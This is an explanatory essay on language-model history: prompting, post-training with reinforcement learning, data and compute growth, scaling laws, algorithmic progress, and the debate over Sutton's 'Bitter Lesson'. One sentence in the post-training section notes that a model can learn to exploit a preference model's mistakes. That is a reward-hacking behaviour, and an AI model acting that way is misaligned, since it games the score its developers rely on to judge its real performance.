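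Prompts could also improve reasoning. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), an online textbook updated since its release, describes chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt include intermediate steps as well as answers. Even adding "Let's think step by step" helped. Each step the model writes becomes part of the text it is continuing, so it can work out 17 × 24 by writing 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 before giving the total.

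### Training after pretraining

A pretrained model continues text, which isn't always what a user wants. Given a question, it might write five more, because many web pages contain lists of questions. Developers therefore train the model further on examples of requests and good answers. This step, called instruction tuning, uses the same loss as pretraining.

The next stage is usually reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) distinguishes two sources for the score. One is a second network that learns to predict people's preferences from their comparisons of answers. OpenAI used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make GPT-3 better at following instructions. It works for requests with no single right answer, but the language model can learn to exploit the second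 network's mistakes. The other source, used for mathematics and programming, is an ordinary program that checks whether the answer matches the known one or the code passes its tests.

Suppose a model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem and two are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the average is 0.25. The two correct answers are 0.75 above the average, so training makes their tokens more likely, including the reasoning that led to the result. The six wrong answers are 0.25 below it, so training makes their tokens less likely. This is the basic idea of GRPO, which *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the standard method for checkable problems.

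*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek applied this approach directly to a pretrained model. Nobody had to write out reasoning for the model to copy. In the DeepSeek-R1 work, published in 2025, the model began to review and correct its own reasoning because doing so led to the right answer more often.

If all eight answers are wrong, they score the same and the model learns nothing from them. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested this limit by rewarding models only for producing one exact film quotation. A model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time eventually learned to do so reliably, but a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never did. At those rates, about 25% of the first model's groups of eight would include at least one correct answer, compared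 with about 4% of the second's.

Clay and colleagues also got past the limit by giving models partial credit for getting closer to the target. The models could then learn behaviour that they had almost never produced before. So reinforcement learning can add abilities as well as strengthen existing ones, but pass-or-fail scoring depends heavily on what the model has already learned in pretraining.

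### How much do the later stages supply?

SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's main models came entirely from training after pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* gives a similar history, in which much of the progress from 2018 to 2023 came from about a million times more pretraining, and companies then turned to reinforcement learning.

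That article describes the newer method as very inefficient. One reason is that pretraining gives the network a correction at every token, while a pass-or-fail score gives it one piece of information after an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, replied that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3.

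Small experiments show how much the answer depends on the task. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), a model with 0.8 billion parameters learned to use a search tool. Reinforcement learning raised its average share of exactly correct answers across seven tests from about 9% to between 27% and 31%. The model had trained on only one of those tests.

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found almost no benefit from reinforcement learning on a different task, diagnosing faults in the training of AI models. Fine-tuning on 1,200 worked examples raised the score from about 31 to 78.5 out of 100. Reinforcement learning then added about 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.3 on problems unlike those in training. On a narrow task with good examples to copy, reinforcement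 learning may have little left to improve.

No source gives a reliable percentage for how much each stage contributes, and one would be hard to define because the stages build on each other. The evidence suggests that pretraining supplies most of the language and general knowledge, while the later stages supply much of the recent improvement in reasoning, mathematics and programming. A model from 2026 has learned from web text, answers that people wrote or chose, and many of its own attempts at problems that a program could check.

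Pretraining could also become the main source of improvement again. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, argued in a post quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that companies had paused pretraining because reasoning offered easier gains. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its pretraining problems, which would let it improve pretraining and reasoning at the same time.

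## What did web text, computing power and algorithms each contribute?

In the 1960s, linguists at Brown University compiled a million words of American English from 500 printed texts. Bengio and colleagues still used this Brown corpus in 2003 to train their neural language model. By 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba was training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Computing power and algorithms also improved greatly over this period, so it is hard to tell how much each of the three contributed.

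### Collecting the text

Most of the text used to train language models comes from the web. A program called a crawler downloads a page, follows its links to other pages, and repeats this billions of times. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has run crawlers since 2008 and lets anyone download the results.

Raw web pages make poor training text because they are full of menus, advertisements and spam, and many are copies of other pages. Developers extract the main text, discard duplicates and then try to keep the better pages. To choose pages for GPT-2, OpenAI relied on users of the discussion site Reddit. Its WebText collection contained only pages they had linked to in posts with enough upvotes. *What Survives a Loop* (2026) lists WebText at 40 gigabytes and more than 8 million documents, which is roughly 10 billion tokens.

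Reddit users link to only a small part of the web. Newer collections start from much broader crawls and use a classifier, a program that learns to sort good text from bad. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives the example of UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model. Alibaba's team labelled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

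The table below shows how the amount of text has grown. From GPT-3 on, the figures are for tokens used in pretraining. The figures for GPT-3 and Chinchilla come from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), and the Llama 3.1 figure comes from *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025). The later figures come from the developers' own reports: Alibaba's, *Kimi K2* (2025), *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), *Motif 3* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026).

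| Year | Collection or model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Brown corpus | 1 million words |
| 1990 | IBM's French-to-English translation program | about 100 million words of English |
| 2007 | Google's n-gram models | up to 2 trillion tokens |
| 2019 | WebText, for GPT-2 | roughly 10 billion tokens |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 300 billion tokens |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion tokens |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 | about 15 trillion tokens |
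| 2025 | Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion tokens |
| 2025 | Qwen3 | 36 trillion tokens |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 33 trillion tokens |
| 2026 | Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion tokens |
| 2026 | K2-Horizon | 22 trillion tokens (15.1 trillion for the largest model) |

The recent figures aren't exactly comparable, because developers divide text into tokens differently. Motif 3's 12.5 trillion tokens would count as more than 15 trillion under the methods its developers used for comparison.

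### Computing power

Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A computer can work out each number in the result without waiting for the others. Graphics processors suit this well because their makers designed them to calculate the colours of many pixels at once for video games. They have thousands of simple cores that perform the same operation on different numbers, while an ordinary processor has a fairly small number of faster, more versatile cores.

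A standard approximation for the compute used in training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the network makes its prediction. Backpropagation then takes about four more operations per parameter. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives about 3.2 × 10²³ operations.

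Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses 49 billion per token, so only the 49 billion count in the formula. In the table below, Epoch AI estimated the first figure and the one for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The figure for Gopher, a 2021 model from Google's AI company DeepMind, comes from Hoffmann and colleagues. The others are calculated with the formula.

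| Year | Model | Parameters used per token | Operations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | A recurrent language model from Johns Hopkins University | not listed | 5.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| 2021 | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.8 × 10²³ |
| 2022 | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8-billion-parameter version | 8 billion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| 2025 | Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
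| 2025 | Grok 4 | not disclosed | about 5 × 10²⁶ |
| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

Grok 4's training run was the largest that Epoch AI had estimated as of mid-2026. It used about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, which used almost six million times as much as the 2010 model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

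Most of this growth came from higher spending rather than better chips. The computing power a dollar buys has risen by about 49% a year since 2023, while the cost of the largest training runs has risen about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two gives roughly the fivefold annual growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* identifies larger clusters of chips as probably the biggest single factor since 2018.

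The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips. One H100 doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, would take about 25 years to repeat GPT-3's training. Colossus 2 could in principle do the same amount of arithmetic in about nine minutes.

### Scaling laws

Companies were willing to spend this much partly because they could predict what they would get for it. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained networks on increasing amounts of data for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In all four, the error followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of the data cut the error by about the same percentage until the error approached a minimum. The pattern held for several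 network designs.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found power laws for model size and compute as well as data. Some held across a more than ten-million-fold range. Details such as the number of layers mattered little within a wide range. They concluded that the best way to use a large compute budget was to train a very large model on a fairly modest amount of text and end training well before the model stopped improving.

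Developers largely followed this advice. Between 2020 and early 2022, the biggest models grew from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, but most were still trained on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind then trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in the same proportion. With ten times the compute, they would have made both about 3.2 times as large, whereas Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times as large and used 1.8 times as much text.

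They traced part of the disagreement to how training programs adjust parameters. The adjustments usually start large and get smaller, and the small ones near the end lower the loss noticeably. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, regardless of how much text they wanted to study. When they measured the loss partway through, the adjustments were still too large, so the model looked worse than it would have after a shorter run planned to end at that point. Many of their models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

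Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in a formula:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The first term is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can predict every word of a text. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. Doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about 21%, and doubling the text cuts the third by about 18%.

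To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. The formula gives these predictions:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.690 | 1.690 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
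| Total | 1.99 | 1.94 |

By this formula, Gopher's limited training text adds almost five times as much to its loss as its limited size does, and even an infinitely large model trained on the same 300 billion tokens would only match Chinchilla.

Despite a difference of only 0.05 in the loss, Chinchilla did much better than Gopher on tests. It scored 67.6% on exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and averaged 65.1% on 62 other varied tasks, against 54.4%. The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla's training procedure was also slightly different, and it covers only two large models. Still, the smaller model did better, as predicted, and was cheaper to run.

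The formula itself turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from the coloured dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

which gives about 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The original numbers had been rounded too much, and the program that fitted them had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The correction removed a contradiction. The old formula implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the team's other two methods also pointed to about 20. The new one agrees with them.

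The corrected formula supports Chinchilla's balance between model size and text, but suggests that the amount of text was less decisive. It now predicts that an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's text would reach a loss of 1.95, somewhat better than Chinchilla's. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) fitted a separate formula to results from a different collection of web text. That formula put the best use of Gopher's compute at 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's own figures.

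Developers now often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 used nearly 1,900. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the 20-token rule gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but does not include the cost of using the model afterwards. A company that expects many users can save money by training a small model for longer than the rule recommends.

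### What better algorithms added

Researchers usually measure improvements in algorithms by how much compute they save. A new method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute counts as a tenfold gain. From data on hundreds of language models, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that these gains had compounded to about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They inferred this total from published results and did not test the individual inventions.

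In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a small modern transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components cut the compute by less than half. The figures here come from a later revision of the paper, which first appeared in November 2025.

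The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing an LSTM with a transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. Even including published estimates for other improvements, such as better data and mixture of experts, the total stayed below 100-fold, so most of the 22,000-fold gain did not appear at this small scale.

The team then trained LSTMs and transformers of different sizes to see how the gap between them changed. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. According to the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Transformers with and without the later improvements had almost parallel curves, so the gain from those improvements hardly grew.

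Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023. They also calculated how much compute developers would save by switching from Kaplan's balance of model size and amount of training text to Hoffmann's.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times |
| From Kaplan's balance to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times |
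| All the smaller changes they counted | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

Because the gains multiply, the comparison uses a logarithmic scale, on which the move to transformers makes up 72% of the total. The factor of about 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 remains unexplained, though better data might account for some of it.

The size of these gains is very uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the estimate for 2023 assumes that the trend continues over roughly another 100,000-fold increase in compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well Hoffmann's formula predicts the loss of larger training runs from smaller ones. The predictions got worse as the gap widened, and the widest gap tested was only about 50-fold. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two curves' slopes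 by 25% in either direction, their total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also couldn't rule out that better settings would have made the LSTMs more competitive.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* makes a similar objection to the extrapolation, but accepts that gains that grow with compute probably explain much of the measured progress. The basic finding is more secure than the figure of 352, because the experiments showed that the transformer's advantage grew with compute and that the later improvements made a much smaller difference. Counting operations may understate the advantage, because LSTMs also use graphics chips less efficiently.

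Another explanation for the large historical gain is that people have credited algorithms with the effects of better text. Beren Millidge (2025) argues for this view in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, though he accepts that new network designs had recently begun to matter more. Patel and Han tested it by taking a typical published training recipe and a typical text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, and training models on combinations of the two. They judged the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while updating the recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

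This fits Gundlach's results, because the comparison started in 2019, when the transformer, the biggest algorithmic gain, was already in use. Better filtering could easily matter more than the adjustments that followed. But these models were small too, trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also point out that many changes to the recipe were meant to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

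### Why the contributions multiply

Each of the three inputs limits what the others can achieve. Google's n-gram models used more than six times as much text as GPT-3, but they mostly stored counts. An LSTM could have learned more from the same text, but it would have gained less from extra compute than a transformer does. And a transformer with plenty of compute but little text soon gains very little from added parameters.

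Giving each input a percentage of the credit is misleading. Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that compute grew about ten-million-fold over roughly the same period as the 22,000-fold algorithmic gain. On a logarithmic scale, compute would account for about 60% of the combined growth. But their results suggest that algorithmic progress was only about 20-fold for a model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 3,360-fold at 2023 levels of compute. Much of the apparent algorithmic progress was therefore available only to people who could afford a lot of compute.

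Separate improvements of the same general kind don't always multiply fully. If Patel and Han's gains from text and recipes had multiplied fully, the total gain would have been about 44-fold. When they directly compared the 2019 text and recipes together with those from 2025, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years.

### Is usable text running out?

If developers follow the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the text they need grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold each year, they need about 2.2 times as much text each year. Had xAI spent all of Grok 4's compute on pretraining, following the rule would have meant using about 2 trillion parameters and 41 trillion tokens, which is more tokens than any model in the first table used. Three more years of growth at that rate would raise the requirement to more than 450 trillion tokens.

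The published amounts of training text have not kept up with that growth. They rose 120-fold from GPT-3 to Qwen3, but DeepSeek-V4, Motif 3 and K2-Horizon, all released later, used less text than Qwen3. This is only weak evidence of a shortage, because the leading American companies rarely publish their figures, and smaller developers may have chosen to use less. About 70% of Motif 3's text came from a public collection prepared by Nvidia.

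Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same Common Crawl data. Better filtering can find more of the useful text in that data, but it can't create new text. Very strict filtering leaves so little text that a model has to train on it dozens of times, which Patel and Han say works less well than using a larger collection of lower average quality.

Developers increasingly fill the gap with synthetic text, meaning text written by language models. For Qwen3, Alibaba used its earlier models to produce trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and computer code. K2-Horizon, developed at a university in Abu Dhabi, has a main training collection of 22 trillion tokens, of which about 10 trillion are synthetic, including worked solutions to mathematics problems and rewritten versions of existing text. The largest K2-Horizon model came first or second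 on most tests of programming and other practical tasks against four rival models with downloadable weights, but it was weaker on expert-level science. These results show that a model trained on a large share of synthetic text can be competitive, but not how it would have performed if the synthetic text had been replaced with the same amount of new human writing.

A model that learns from careless machine-written text can pick up its errors and lose some of the variety of human writing, a problem known as model collapse. To reduce that risk, DeepSeek filters out web pages generated automatically in bulk. Developers can still train on synthetic text they produce themselves, since they can choose the subject and check at least some of the answers.

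Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) forecasts that a lack of data would slow rapid self-improvement by AI without preventing it. Patel and Han regard the value of synthetic text as an open question. Current evidence points to a growing shortage of new human writing on the public web, but it doesn't show that the shortage has stopped models from improving. Developers can also make more use of reinforcement learning, which needs much less new text.

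## Did computing power decide the outcome?

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks a single pattern explains most of the history of AI. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods that exploit growing compute have beaten methods built on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". The argument has four steps:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so researchers have far more of it a few years after they start a project.
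2. Building human knowledge into a program helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying.
3. In the long run such programs stop improving, and the built-in knowledge can even hold back further progress.
4. Search (trying out many possible sequences of steps) and learning keep improving as compute grows, so they eventually win.

If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, it quadruples over a three-year project and grows about a hundredfold in ten years. A hand-built method can therefore look best throughout a doctoral project and still lose later to a method that uses the added computing power.

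The third step needs the most defence, because a program could in principle have both built-in knowledge and plenty of compute. Sutton accepts this but thinks the two compete in practice. Researchers have limited time, they get attached to their own approach, and hand-built knowledge makes a program more complicated and harder to scale. He also thinks the world is too complex for people to write down, and that they should stop looking for simple theories of things such as space and objects. The rule about the lengths of pens and boxes was one such theory.

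### Four cases

Sutton's first case is chess, where Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 mainly through deep search on special hardware. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking one move further ahead multiplies the possibilities by about 35 unless the program can rule some out. More compute lets the program look further ahead. Researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of chess were dismayed, and objected that people don't play by brute force.

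Deep Blue's win supports Sutton's argument about search, but it isn't evidence for neural networks, because Deep Blue was a symbolic program. Sutton notes that learning played little part in it, so people must have told it what makes a position good.

Go followed about 20 years later and is a better case for learning. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined search with practice against itself, and its successor AlphaZero did better without learning from any human games. AlphaZero also had a different architecture, as Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, so game-playing AI is not quite the clean natural experiment that a 2026 article on Econlib, an economics website, calls it. More importantly, AlphaZero started with the rules of the game, so it could generate as many valid practice games as its hardware allowed. For most problems, compute can't produce the data this way.

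Sutton describes a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s. Some programs used knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat a recording as the product of a sequence of hidden states, such as speech sounds, and estimate the probabilities statistically. The statistical methods won. But they needed examples as well as compute, and both became more plentiful over the following decades. Banko and Brill's programs for choosing between confusable words improved greatly when they had more text. The speech case is good evidence against relying on hand-written knowledge, but it can't show that compute mattered more than data.

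Researchers in computer vision had spent years designing features by hand, such as detectors for edges. The turning point came in 2012, when Hinton's team entered a neural network in a contest that used 1.2 million labelled images in 1,000 categories. For *La revanche des neurones*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) interviewed a vision researcher who remembered the leading rival entries having error rates of about 27%, against 17% for Hinton's team. The researcher also recalled that when the results came out, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford asked LeCun whether these networks were fundamentally different from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun answered that they were exactly the same.

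If so, an old design won once it had enough compute and data, much as Sutton would predict. The same witness also credited the extraordinary programming that made several graphics chips work together, and said the network "would never have worked" without it. The network also relied on people to label all the images.

Sutton picked these four cases knowing how they had ended, and all of them support his argument. A fairer test would start from a list of AI problems drawn up in advance and count the ones where huge amounts of compute failed. "In the long run" also has no deadline, so if a hand-built system is still ahead, a supporter can always say that it will lose eventually. Translation and word sense disambiguation give the argument some extra support, since both moved from rules to statistics to neural networks, but both tasks also have plenty of examples to learn from. In the interview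 with Patel, Sutton called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that might not apply to the next 70 years.

### Where the human effort went

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that AI still needed just as much human ingenuity, and that people were now putting it into designing networks and preparing data.

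Brooks's main example was the convolutional network, the type that LeCun had developed and Hinton's team used. An object is the same object wherever it appears in a picture, and the designers built this fact into the network. The network slides one small filter across the whole image, so whatever it learns about a cat's ear in one corner applies everywhere. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, connecting every pixel to each of 10,000 units takes 100 million connection strengths, while a 3-by-3 filter has nine, which the network reuses at every position. Brooks thought that making a network learn from scratch that position doesn't change an object would be pedantic and take an enormous amount of computation.

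Labels can carry human knowledge too. People see a stop sign as red in almost any light, but one network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. Brooks said that if developers fix such mistakes by collecting and labelling more images, they are building in knowledge about colour as surely as if they had programmed it. He called it "sleight of hand" not to count this work.

Sutton has since said he never meant that AI could do without clever algorithms. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he explained that "you want fancy algorithms that will scale with computation". On this reading, convolution is a scalable algorithm that happens to contain a little knowledge, so it doesn't count against the lesson.

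People don't have to design a new network for every subject. The transformer's designers didn't have to build in knowledge of medicine or French, whereas the rules in the expert system XCON applied only to Digital's computers. The transformer also made fewer assumptions than the LSTM about how to process a sentence, and its advantage over the LSTM grew with compute.

Brooks's point about data has held up better. Next-word prediction needs no labels, but developers still use a lot of judgement when they choose text, write example answers and decide which results to reward. Patel and Han's experiments, in which better text saved more compute than better training recipes, suggest that this work matters a lot. It still takes much less effort per fact than interviewing a specialist.

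Brooks also thought Sutton's approach would become too expensive. Some computer architects were reporting that the time it took for a chip's computing power to double was growing from one year to twenty, and a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, against 20 for a human brain. Brooks was wrong about what companies would pay for, and training compute kept growing fast because they spent more. Sutton's first step, that massively more computation "inevitably becomes available", also needs correcting, because much of the recent growth depended on investors deciding to buy it. The Econlib article compares this spending to the Manhattan Project, which people had doubted because it seemed too expensive.

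Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, made a more limited objection in 2019, arguing that built-in models matter where data are scarce. His *Deep Learning from Small Data* (2016) described building symmetries into networks so that they need fewer examples. A microscope image of cells, for instance, has no right way up. A network designed to treat all four quarter-turns of an image as equivalent learns about four orientations from one labelled image.

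Sutton could answer that data become more plentiful over time, as photographs have, but cheaper chips don't create more patients with a rare disease. Welling's objection doesn't affect Sutton's lesson for Go, where a program can generate its own examples, but it weakens the lesson wherever examples are expensive or can't be produced.

### Are language models an example of the lesson?

Sutton only partly agrees with the many people who treat large language models as the best proof of the bitter lesson. When Patel interviewed him in September 2025, he said that language models scale with compute but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected programs that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed. He complained that language models were "starting in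 the wrong place". Patel, not Sutton, called them a "dead end", in his title and introduction.

Sutton gave several reasons. A language model learns what a person would say, which he thinks is different from learning what will happen in the world. When it talks to a user, it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing, because predicting words isn't a goal it can achieve or fail to achieve. Its parameters also stay fixed while people use it, so it can't learn from surprises. A child or a squirrel, by contrast, tries things and sees what happens.

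Patel replied that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, from which it can learn by experience. This fits reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail scoring, where a model learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong. A network choosing at random among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would produce a particular two-token answer about once in 2.5 billion tries. A pretrained model gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on them.

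In a follow-up that October, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), Patel argued that imitation and reinforcement learning are not sharply distinct, since both correct a model's guesses and differ mainly in how long each guess is. Patel compared human text to fossil fuels, a temporary energy source that was needed to reach the next one.

Sutton had already answered part of this in the interview. He agreed that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful, but said it always had been in practice, because researchers got locked into it. When Patel mentioned that models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton said mathematics was a special case. Its rules are known, so a program can work out the consequences of each step without learning how the world responds.

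*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Patel and Sutton were partly talking past each other. Patel had science and engineering in mind as examples of intelligence, while Sutton was thinking of infants.

The results of 2026 support Patel's view on science, or at least on mathematics. Claude, which began by imitating human text, helped Alpöge find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Williams reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step. So starting from human knowledge did not limit language models to what people already knew. But the proof was in Lean, where a program can check which steps are valid, so it doesn't refute Sutton's objection about learning how the physical world behaves.

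In the Sequoia podcast, Sutton called language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They improved enormously with more compute, but he expects the limited supply of human text to hold them back. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* quotes the computer scientist Alexei Efros, who thinks text has already run out but is more optimistic about images, video and touch.

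Sutton also dismissed synthetic data as "a big mistake" because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Khurram Javed, his former student and fellow co-founder of the company Oak Lab, added that people still have to decide which synthetic data are good. K2-Horizon was competitive after training on a collection that was almost half synthetic, which is evidence against Sutton's claim. It doesn't refute Javed's point, because people designed that collection.

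Javed was much closer to Patel on pretraining itself. He said developers could do as much of it as they liked, and that the real disagreement was about stopping the learning afterwards. He named two models from the coding company Cursor as partial exceptions, because the company updates their parameters using data from many users at once. Updating a network on one example at a time tends to destroy what it has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Oak Lab is trying to solve this by giving each connection its own learning rate and regularly adding new, random units.

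Nobody has yet built a system that learns only from its own experience and has anything like a language model's range of abilities, so Sutton's prediction that such systems will surpass language models remains unproven. Javed expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first.

### Chips, funding and shared tools

Sutton treats compute as something that any general method can use. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) objects that available hardware suits some ideas better than others. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it fits existing chips and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

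Neural networks are Hooker's main example of an idea held back for decades by unsuitable hardware. Researchers had convolutional networks by 1982 and were training them with backpropagation by 1989, but most of the field didn't accept deep networks as promising until the 2010s. Ordinary processors were slow at the calculations, partly because all data had to pass through one channel between processor and memory. Graphics chips did them much faster. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

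Programming languages and hardware had earlier favored symbolic AI. Lisp and Prolog, the field's main programming languages until the mid-1990s, suited logical rules and made neural networks awkward to write. Several specialized computers of the 1980s, including those of Japan's Fifth Generation project, were also better suited to logic. Hooker therefore suspects that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because of its tools.

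The same thing could be happening to today's alternatives. Capsule networks, designed to handle rotated objects better, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on chips optimised for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, and suggests that language models that generate text by diffusion could lose out for lack of efficient hardware. Saphra and colleagues reply that researchers can influence hardware too, by developing algorithms for chips that aren't widely available yet, which would create a market for them. That is hard, since Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop.

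The hardware lottery explains the long delay for neural networks well, but it explains less about why the transformer beat the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by counting arithmetic operations, which removes most of the advantage a model gets from suiting the chip it runs on, and the transformer still needed far fewer operations.

Citations show when each approach was popular. Cardon and colleagues searched a database for publications using the vocabulary of each camp, and found about 106,000 on neural networks and 66,000 on symbolic AI. They compared how often other researchers cited each set of publications between 1935 and 2005. Neural networks emerged alongside cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, but symbolic AI dominated from the early 1960s. Neural networks clearly took the lead again in the mid-1990s. In a separate set of papers mentioning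 "artificial intelligence", the 100 most-cited authors also fell into two distinct groups.

The date counts against the hardware explanation, because it comes before researchers began training networks on graphics chips. But the measure is a ratio, so it also rises when symbolic AI declines, and expert systems had just lost much of their market. The search would also have picked up papers by engineers using small neural networks for practical jobs. Cardon and colleagues conclude that the shift came from a long controversy in which researchers redefined what they were building, rather than from one scientific model proving more valid than another. The citations can't establish that, and the paper's own account of the 2012 contest suggests otherwise, because the vision researchers were reacting to a ten-point lead on a test they had already accepted.

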